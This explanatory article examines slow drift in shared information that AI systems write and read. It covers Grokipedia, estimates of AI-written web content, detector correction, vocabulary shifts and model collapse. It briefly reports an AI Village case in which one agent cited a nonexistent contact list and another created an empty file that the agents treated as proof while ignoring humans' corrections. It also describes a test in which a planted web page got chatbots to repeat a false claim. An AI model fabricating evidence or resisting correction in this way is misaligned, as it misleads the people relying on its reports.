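# Slow drift in shared information that many AI agents write and read

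## What is a shared information commons, and what counts as slow drift?

An information commons is a body of text that many parties can add to and read from. The web is the largest, and smaller ones include Wikipedia, the research literature and a work team's shared notes. People used to write nearly all of this text. AI systems now write a growing part of it and are also among its heaviest readers, since chatbots search the web before they answer and developers train new models on copies of it. Slow drift is a gradual change in the content of a commons that new evidence about the world does not explain. It builds up from many small contributions, each innocent on its own, so it can happen without an attacker.

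The online encyclopedia Grokipedia shows how AI models' writing and reading connect. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. A day later, Paoli (2025), reporting for *Fortune*, found 885,279 articles there, many crediting Wikipedia at the end. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and assembles their references. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit. Each article is in effect a model's answer to a question about its subject, published as a web page.

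Other AI systems soon cited those pages. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) used data from Ahrefs, the search-marketing company where Law works, and counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and similar products. The average Grokipedia page was then 67 days old. Wikipedia had 24.9 million citations, about 70 times as many, but it had an estimated 1,615 times as many page views from people using search engines. Relative to that human audience, AI products cited Grokipedia more often than Wikipedia.

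The last step is training. A developer who copies the web today to build a new model will probably collect the Grokipedia article, the Wikipedia article on the same subject, and any page made from a chatbot's answer that cites either. Outsiders can rarely check this for a particular model, and xAI has not disclosed what Grok trained on. But Wikipedia is known to have supplied about 3% of the weighted training mix of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles also overlap heavily. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subject using a standard score of similarity in meaning, and the pairs averaged 0.79, against about 0.62 for mismatched articles. An error in both encyclopedias would appear in the new model's training data as two sources in agreement.

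### How text gets into a model

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets mainly during pretraining. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment across an enormous collection of documents, and a training program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The weights then normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Each document in the collection has some effect on the weights, but nothing in them shows which document an effect came from.

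Text can also reach a model through its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The documents affect that one answer, and the system can list them. This is how a chatbot can cite a page written after its training.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning a step, acting through tools, observing the outcome and repeating, and does not count a system without the loop as an agent. The tools may include a web search, a code editor or a folder of files. Agent memory here means text that the surrounding software saves and later puts back into the model's input. When several agents share this memory, it becomes a small commons.

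Reid and colleagues use the word "substrate" for the medium that agents share, such as a network or a file system, and "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. Two agents can therefore be linked without exchanging a message, for example when one saves a file on Monday and the other opens it on Thursday. Most of the influence discussed here is indirect in this way.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that a system stores, updates and uses to guide its actions. The term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. It suits a commons because a statement in a shared file can steer a dozen agents regardless of what any of them "thinks".

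### The channels and their speeds

AI-written text returns to AI readers through five main channels. The delays below are rough estimates and depend on how often a service refreshes its index or a company trains a model.

| Channel | How the text returns | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes | One agent saves a file or memory entry and another opens it | Seconds to minutes |
| Search | A search engine indexes a page and a RAG system places it in a model's input | Hours to days |
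| Recommendation | A ranking program gives more exposure to text that has already drawn clicks, votes or links | Hours to weeks |
| Citation | An answer, article or paper refers to the text and later writers follow the reference | Days on the web, months or years in journals |
| Training | A developer collects the text and trains the next model on it | Months to years, or one model generation |

One test measured how quickly a false claim can spread through search. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first and cited an invented championship as evidence. According to the result quoted in CleanTechnica (2026), Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. This was an easy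 case because the page had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for the subject.

AI-written pages also turn up in answers to ordinary questions. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them and checked it with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% as AI-written, with wide differences between services: 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These are probably underestimates, because Pangram missed nearly a third of the articles in a trial on 105 from sites that journalists had identified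 as AI-generated. The audit did not test whether the AI-written pages were accurate, but it does show that AI services regularly draw on such pages through web search.

Shared notes are the fastest channel and perhaps the untidiest. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes how a memory that agents only add to fills with duplicates, stale advice, overgeneralised lessons and contradictions, which later searches then retrieve. The problem gets worse when agents write at the same time. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) compares the result to the consistency problems of databases that keep several copies of the same record.

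Training is slow, but its effects last. If an editor corrects a web page, a RAG system can pick up the correction the next time its index refreshes. A model that learned the old version keeps it in its weights until further training, and people may keep using that model for years. Through the faster channels, agents may read, summarise and republish a statement hundreds of times before a developer collects text for the next model. The training channel has drawn the most theoretical attention. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "collective quality deterioration" as a risk wherever AI agents supply each other's training data, and contrasts it with a web on which people correct the models' errors before the next round of training.

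### Telling drift from its neighbours

Wikipedia's smaller language editions are a nearly pure case of slow drift. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations (*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*). The people who add such articles mostly mean well, and one clumsy article does little harm. But translation programs learn a small language from whatever text is online, so the errors made by one generation of programs become training data for the next.

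Something similar has happened to individual Wikipedia articles on a smaller scale. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes paid contributors who used AI to translate existing articles. The translations contained swapped sources, new sentences with no source, and in some cases new paragraphs whose references had nothing to do with the subject. Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the contributors, and by late 2026 the project prohibited nearly all contributions made with the help of language models, according to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026). The measured effect on Wikipedia as a whole looks modest so far, at roughly 1% in certain categories of article according to *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*.

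Poisoning differs from drift because somebody plants the text to change what readers conclude. Germain's page was a harmless example. It had one author and one purpose, and deleting it would have removed the only support for the claim.

A cascading failure starts with one agent's error, though nobody intends harm. The next agent accepts the error as valid input, and the consequences widen at each step. An investigator with complete logs could trace the failure back to that first error.

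A practical test for slow drift is whether the same change in the commons would have happened without a given contribution. Slow drift would have happened whichever contribution was removed, because each added only a little and the others pushed the same way. A change caused by a planted text or a cascade usually would not have. The test becomes less reliable over time, because other writers may repeat a planted claim in good faith until it no longer depends on the original page, and the attack then behaves like drift. Intent is also hard to infer from a text. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) makes the related point that AI-written material adds to the work of moderating a commons whether it comes from good intentions or from an attack.

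When measuring drift, the most important thing to distinguish it from is legitimate updating, since a healthy commons changes all the time. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, and every encyclopedia article on the company should have changed that month, but Grokipedia's did not. *Grokipedia stories*, by Masnick and Moody on the blog Techdirt, describes an investigation by the legal publication Lawfare, which found that the site had in effect stopped accepting edits in April. Suggestions to add the share sale, some made the day after it, were still "in review". Comparing the article with its own earlier versions would have shown no drift, even though the article was becoming less accurate. Whether a commons has changed is therefore not enough to show whether it has drifted or is healthy. Judging either requires an outside record of what happened in the world.

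### "Shared-understanding drift"

The fullest official treatment of the problem is an August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body. They wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and it carries the name of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The report catalogues ways in which groups of agents fail. One is "shared-understanding drift", in which a group's shared reference (its vocabulary, conventions, and treatment of files and other artefacts) diverges from the truth over time as the agents adapt to one another.

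Slow drift is defined as having "no seed error or decision point to locate", which distinguishes it from two other failures in the catalogue. A failure that starts with a seed error is a cascade. If there is a decision point, typically a round of discussion followed by a vote, the failure is false consensus, where agents talk each other into a wrong conclusion or share the same blind spot from the start. In drift, every agent may reason validly from the material in front of it.

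The "task verification gap" lets this happen. Each agent checks its own work against the information it holds, but no stage checks the whole against the user's original request, so a chain of small reinterpretations can pass every local check. Suppose a manager asks for a list of "active customers". One agent reads this as customers with an open account, the next as anyone who has logged in this year, and a third writes the second reading into the team's shared glossary. A reviewer looking at any one of these steps would not catch a mistake.

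Reid and colleagues' own example fits their definition imperfectly because, as they acknowledge, it began with a seed error. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another, Claude Sonnet, went to look for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real and spent four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Reid and colleagues present the case as a cascade that set off a drift. The drift is the useful part of the example, because the false belief spread through a file and resisted correction as long as agents kept finding that file.

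The Australian definition needs some adjustment to apply to the web instead of a workplace. It covers fast drift as well as gradual drift, and it assumes that agents have a common task that somebody set, which the web lacks. The web's nearest equivalent to the verification gap is that each writer, human or machine, checks a statement against the sources at hand, but no one is responsible for checking the whole collection against the world.

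### Four things that can drift

"Drift" can refer to at least four properties of a commons, and measuring one may give no information about the others. Suppose 100 web pages discuss a dam, and a reader scores each from −1 (the dam was a disaster) to +1 (a triumph). Half the pages score −1 and half +1, so the mean is 0 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. AI systems then rewrite all the pages in a balanced tone, and each now scores 0. The mean is unchanged, but the variance has fallen to 0 and both original opinions are gone. This kind of drift is a loss of variety, which is also part of model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose rare content.

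The average framing of pages can shift while their variety stays the same. If half the pages start at −0.5 and half at +0.5, and every page becomes 0.2 more favourable, the mean rises from 0 to 0.2 and the variance stays at 0.25. A researcher who tracked only the spread of opinion would miss this shift.

Particular factual beliefs need their own measure because measures of tone and variety don't detect changes in them. The pages could come to give 1962 as the year of the dam's completion when the true year is 1926, with no change in how warmly they describe it. To catch that, someone has to pick out the claim, count the pages that assert it, and check it against an outside record. Counting agreement alone is not enough, because agreement can rise sharply while the number of errors barely changes. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared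 agents that could read a shared store with agents that could not. With one family of closed models, reading the store raised the number of statements the agents put forward from 2.2 to 8.3 per test setup. The number of false statements stayed at 0.5, and the share of setups that ended with a false belief in the store hardly differed (42% with reading, 45% without). Reading the store had mostly added agreement, including agreement with falsehoods that had come in from outside. Agents built on Qwen, an open-weight model family from China, showed no such increase, so the effect depends on the model.

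The last property is knowledge of where claims came from, which can decay even while every sentence stays true. PolitiFact, the American fact-checking organisation, found Grokipedia entries that were nearly identical to Wikipedia's except that references were wrong or missing. Such an entry would pass a test of wording, tone or accuracy. The damage appears only when someone doubts a sentence and tries to trace it, so measuring it requires checking the references themselves, by counting how many claims have one and how many of those references lead to a document that supports the claim.

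## How much of the web is written by AI, and what has changed in it?

Estimates from 2026 put the AI share of the web anywhere from 10% to 50%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Prevalence here means the share of documents in a defined collection that AI systems wrote or edited, so any figure depends on the collection. But two studies that used the same archive and the same detection program still got very different results. In 2022 Europol, the European police agency, forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025), and all of the estimates are far below that.

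### The main estimates

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages across all languages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies much of the public web and supplies training text to many AI developers. The pages came from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. Using two detection programs and correcting for their errors, the researchers estimate that 23.6% of such pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

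AI text is much more common on the edges of the web than at its centre. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. In the most central tier, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central tier, which is largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The two least central tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021. People who browse by following links will therefore see less AI text than the overall share suggests, while developers who collect training text page by page will see more unless they filter it.

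*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US-based Pew Research Center, also used Common Crawl but found a much lower figure. It sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

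Two other studies looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled the oldest saved copies of pages in the Internet Archive and found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* examined 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 and found that about half of new articles had been primarily AI-generated since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing firm that helps companies attract traffic from search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. However, it describes its method in detail, and each of its three detectors flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated.

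*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) counted whole websites instead of pages. The researchers examined 15 pages from each of 117,069 sites, looking for sites whose prose was mostly machine-generated with little human input. Such sites made up 20.9% of those that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022, and 13.6% of those in Bing's results for a set of how-to searches in 2025. The 2025 and 2026 figures are lower bounds, because the free detector they used misses much of the text from the newest models.

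| Source | Collection | Minimum text | AI share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, every language | 500 characters | 23.6% | August 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | 500 characters | 32.8% | August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | None reported | 10% | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | None reported | 35% | July 2026 |
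| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | One paragraph of 100 words | About 35% | Mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | 100 words | About 50% | Early 2026 |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | English-language websites | 15 pages of substantial prose | 20.9% | January to July 2026 |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how much of the web is written by AI depend most on the age of the pages counted. A snapshot of the web includes pages that have not changed since before chatbots were available, and these lower the AI-written share. Pew's figure rises from 10% to 35% when the count includes only pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

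Graphite found that the AI share of new articles stopped rising in early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages began rising faster at about that time. The share among all pages can keep growing after the share among new pages levels off, because new pages continue to replace old ones, but its growth should slow. Suppose a sixth of an archive's pages turn over each year and half of the new pages are AI-written. An archive that starts with 10% AI text gains about 7 percentage points in a year, and one that starts with 24% gains about 4. The faster growth since January 2025 therefore needs another explanation. AI text may be spreading through pages that are not articles, such as shop and company pages, or site owners may be using AI to rewrite old pages. One of the two estimates may also be wrong.

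Graphite counted only articles and lists that carry a publication date and a label in their code identifying them as articles. Companies that publish in bulk to attract search traffic favour this format, so the 50% figure is not a share of the whole web.

The share of pages containing AI text also varies with language and length. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text, against 17.0% of pages with no English. Pages of at least 300 words were about twice as likely to contain it as pages with fewer than 150 words (30.2% against 15.2%), so a study that leaves out short pages will tend to report a higher share.

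Weighting has a similar effect. Dolezal and colleagues took one address from each host, according to Visokay and colleagues, so a site with five pages counts as much as one with a million. This probably raises the estimate, because AI text is more common on small sites. Visokay and colleagues instead weighted their sample to represent all eligible pages in each snapshot, which gives large sites more influence.

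The studies also differ in how they treat edited text. Most count a page as AI text if a person wrote it and a chatbot then reworked it, whereas He, Govindan and colleagues tried to exclude such pages. When they had language models polish 328 human-written sites, their method flagged at most three in any trial. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a writer may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit, which blurs the line between human and AI text. Light editing can still change the tone and wording of a commons, so both definitions are useful for studying drift. But a prevalence of 24% does not mean that 24% of pages had no human author.

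### Correcting a count for detector error

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its false-positive rate is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it correctly flags. The flagged share of a collection combines correct and incorrect flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

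true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 10% of pages as AI-written, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 11.4%. Out of 1,000 pages, 114 would then be AI-written and 886 human. The detector would flag about 91 of the AI pages and 9 of the human ones, for a total of 100, or 10%.

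Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used it to estimate how many papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, were AI-generated. They estimated that review papers were more likely to be AI-generated than other papers, but the other papers were so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-generated ones.

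The correction can be large, and can go in either direction. If the detector in the example caught only 36% of AI pages, the same 10% flag rate would imply a true share of about 26%. If it caught 72% but wrongly flagged 4.5% of human pages, the true share would be about 8%. False positives matter most when AI text is rare. He, Govindan and colleagues calculate that if 5% of sites were machine-generated and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human sites, about a sixth of the flagged sites would be human, even if the detector missed nothing.

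The hard part is measuring the detector's false positive and false negative rates. To estimate the false positive rate, Visokay and colleagues used 30 web snapshots from before 2022, when AI text was rare, and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, the free version of Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A check with Pangram's paid version supports treating these flags as mistakes. The free version flagged 1,593 of 20,100 old pages, while the paid version flagged none of those and only two others.

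Sensitivity is harder to establish because the web has no labelled collection of AI pages. The researchers had to use test collections, and the free version of Pangram had trained on part of one of them. Its measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text was 90% with that collection included and about 73% without it. Using the higher figure would have lowered the prevalence estimate by roughly a fifth. The estimates for other languages are much less certain, because sensitivity was only 36% and the test texts came from models of about 2023.

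Visokay and colleagues repeated the calculation under 16 other sets of assumptions. The estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version where AI prevalence could change over time and the detectors' accuracy could shift once after 2021. It rose to 27.7% in a version with no shift in accuracy, which fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial that let accuracy change gradually, the final figure ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change the researchers allowed. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore understates the real uncertainty.

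The estimate also depends heavily on one program, Pangram. The second detector, Binoculars, was almost uninformative on these pages, and it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent English pages that Pangram flagged. Dolezal and colleagues and Pew also used versions of Pangram, as did Graphite for one of its three detectors, so a weakness in Pangram could affect several estimates. He, Govindan and colleagues provide some independent support. They relied on Binoculars, but judged each site by the pattern of scores across 15 pages, which was far more accurate than judging single pages.

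### Two studies of the same archive that disagree

Pew sampled only English pages, so its 10% is better compared with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages than with their overall 23.6%. If Pew's sample also included pages that mix English with another language, the comparable figure would be about 28%. Both studies used Common Crawl and the free version of Pangram, and their final snapshots were about a month apart.

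Detector error alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Pew did not correct its count for this error, but its detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A correction would raise Pew's figure from 10% to 32.8% only if the detector caught about 28% of AI pages, far below the roughly 72% that Visokay and colleagues measured on English test text.

Differences in how the two teams prepared the text probably explain part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of it. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which also contain menus, footers and other text that surrounds an article. The teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of pages if they skipped the extraction step and counted all English pages.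 Pew's figure of 10% is below that range, although Visokay and colleagues say the range "brackets" it, so roughly three to nine percentage points remain unexplained.

The AI share of the English web in mid-2026 could be anywhere from a tenth to a third, because no one has yet run both methods on the same pages. The studies agree much more on the trend and on which sites have the most AI text. In Pew's samples, the share of .com pages flagged for AI text rose from about 1% in 2021 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Both studies found the most AI text on .com sites, less on .org, and the least on .edu and .gov.

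### Six tests of what AI text does to the web

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the content of the web had changed as AI text spread. They found a measure for each of six common beliefs about AI text, calculated it for 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025, and compared it with each month's AI share. In the table, a correlation of +1 means that the measure and the AI share rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they had no linear relationship. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

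| Belief | Measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | +0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | +0.56 | 0.0003 |
| False statements become more common | Share of checked claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages link less to outside sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
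| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far a file-compression program can shrink it | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles converge | Overlap in three-character sequences between pairs of pages | +0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two results were statistically significant. They correspond to two kinds of drift described earlier, a loss of variety and a shift in framing. The study found no significant change in accuracy, links, density or style, but most of the American adults surveyed alongside it believed that all six changes were happening. The most common belief, held by 83%, was that writing style was becoming uniform.

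These are correlations over 33 months, and the AI share rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose, such as the amount of marketing on the web, would correlate with it too. There is no comparable web without AI to serve as a control.

Comparing individual pages gives more direct evidence. Pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for other pages. If 35% of new pages score 0.70 and the rest stay at 0.34, the overall average rises to about 0.47 without any change in how people write. This does not prove that AI caused the difference, because He, Govindan and colleagues found that machine-generated sites more often sell goods and services, and sales copy tends to be positive whoever writes it.

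The effect on variety is probably smaller so far. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning, pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages 0.053. That is a 33% difference, but both numbers are close to zero because two random web pages are usually about different things. With AI text on 35% of pages, only about 12% of random pairs are two AI pages, so average similarity across the web would rise by only about 4% if mixed pairs are no more alike than human pairs. The effect might be larger among pages on a single subject, which the study did not measure separately.

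The four non-significant results do not show that nothing changed. With 33 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.34 in either direction to count as significant, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. The accuracy test was also limited. A language model picked out up to five factual claims per page, and 50 fact-checkers looked for evidence. Each spent an average of 41 minutes on claims from five pages, or less than two minutes per claim if every page supplied five. Only claims that a checker could refute counted as errors, so a false statement on an obscure subject would often have been labelled "not enough evidence". The link test counted links but did not check whether they supported the text, so it would have missed the broken references that PolitiFact found in Grokipedia.

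### Words and punctuation

The style test in particular was crude, because the overlap of three-character sequences depends mostly on ordinary words that every writer uses. Counts of specific features show a clearer change. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages published after ChatGPT's release in snapshots from the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, with these results per 10,000 words:

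| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| Contrasts on the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The features rose at different times. AI-favoured words nearly doubled in frequency during 2023 and have changed little since 2024. Em dashes were no more common in late 2024 than in 2023, but then more than doubled. One likely reason is that successive models wrote in different styles. The earliest figures are the least certain, since few pages in the first 2023 snapshots could have been published after ChatGPT's release.

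Research papers allow a more careful measurement because databases hold millions of dated abstracts. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they extended each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which suggests that a language model had processed at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

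Combining many such words gave a minimum of 13.5% for 2024. Two separate lists, one of 291 rarer words and one of ten common words, gave almost the same result. This was about twice the excess from pandemic vocabulary, which peaked at 6.9 points in 2021. The pandemic words described a new subject, whereas almost all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic.

The minimum share of papers written with AI's help was around 5% for Britain and Australia and around 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that native English speakers may use AI just as much but delete more of its unnatural phrases, which could explain part of the difference.

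Later work suggests that AI use continued to grow in 2025. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the same approach to its field and estimated that AI had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that a set of 20 AI-favoured words more than doubled in frequency between 2015 and 2025 in both the abstracts and the main text of arXiv papers, with the rise coming after 2022.

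Lists of typical AI words go out of date quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites research by Geng and Trotta in which several of these words dropped sharply in early 2024 once people recognised them, while others kept rising. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covered 1.8 million articles and found such words 81.8% above their expected level between March 2023 and December 2025, though they declined during 2025. A fall like this could mean that authors edit more carefully or that newer models write differently, so it is poor evidence that people use AI less.

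### From chatbots into speech

Word counts in written text also cannot distinguish sentences that a model wrote from sentences by people who have picked up its vocabulary. The two are easier to tell apart in unscripted speech, since people rarely read out a chatbot's words in a live conversation.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. The latest version of the study includes episodes up to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT, using other words whose popularity had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release.

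In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. By early 2026, use in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the expected level, after people had begun to treat the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had stopped overusing it. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in speech.

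An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that researchers had secretly set to favor one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference, but they tested participants only a few minutes later and did not measure how long the habit lasts.

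Kobak and colleagues expect this borrowing to be much smaller and slower than the direct effect of AI on written text, and the podcast results do not contradict them. The borrowing still makes it harder to measure how much of the web is written by AI. Researchers estimate detectors' false-positive rates from text that people wrote before 2022. If people have since begun to write more like chatbots, detectors may now flag more human-written pages as AI than those rates imply.

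## What happens when models are trained on earlier models' text?

The web text that developers collect for training now includes earlier models' output. If each new model learned only from the previous model's output, rare content would start to disappear within a few generations and general quality would then decline, a process called model collapse. In practice, developers keep their older human-written data and select what they add to it, which protects average quality better than it protects rare content. Researchers still dispute whether a steady share of AI text in the training data limits how much a model can gain from more data.

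### How each generation loses something

A model learns from a finite sample of text, which always leaves things out. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then makes a new die weighted to match the results. If a six came up three times, the new die shows a six 30% of the time. If a four never came up, the new die cannot show a four. The chance that ten rolls miss a given face is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so the first re-weighting loses about one of the six faces on average.

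Each later die is made from ten rolls of the one before it. A lost face cannot return, and more faces can still be lost, so eventually the die shows the same face every time, though which face is random. Variety falls at a predictable average rate. The chance that two rolls of the same die differ starts at 83%, falls by a tenth of its value with each generation, and is about 29% after ten generations.

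The same arithmetic applies to rare statements in a large body of text. Suppose a model learned exactly how often each statement appeared in its training data, then sampled at those frequencies to write a new training set of the same size, and each later model did the same. A statement that appeared once in the original set would have a 37% chance of being absent from the next one and an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth generation. A statement that appeared ten times would have an 18% chance of being gone by the tenth generation. These chances depend on how many times the statement appears and hardly at all on the size of the training set.

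Quantities on a continuous scale lose variety too. Take a Gaussian, or bell curve, that describes how favourably web pages write about a dam. Draw M values from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so the result is slightly too small on average:

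expected variance after n generations = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^n

With M = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and about 37% of it remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but in almost every run the variance still shrinks towards zero. The reason is easier to see with a number that is equally likely to rise or fall by 50% at each step. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75% of its starting value. Most runs therefore shrink, while a few with very large values keep the average up.

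The curve's mean also moves slightly in a random direction with each generation. With M = 100 and the corrected estimate, the mean's root-mean-square distance from its starting point after 100 generations is one standard deviation of the original curve. Repeated retraining can therefore shift the average framing of a subject as well as narrow the range of views, even when nothing favours a particular direction.

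*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the corrected Gaussian loop ends with zero variance. The paper treats finite sampling as the main source of error and describes two others, limited capacity and imperfect fitting. Capacity is limited when, for example, half the pages about the dam score −1 and half score +1, because a single bell curve cannot represent both groups. The best fit peaks at 0, where there were no pages, so the next generation learns from opinions that nobody held. Fitting is imperfect when the training procedure finds only an approximation, even though the model could represent the data exactly.

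These errors compound because each generation is trained on the previous generation's mistakes. *ForTIFAI* (2025) ran the Gaussian loop with the maximum-likelihood estimates and again with random noise added to them. The original distribution's tails, its rare extreme values, vanished much sooner with the noise.

The way a model generates text can add to the loss. Most systems have a temperature setting, and a low temperature makes probable words even more likely. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proved that in a closed loop with low-temperature sampling, a single output eventually makes up the whole dataset.

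### The first experiments

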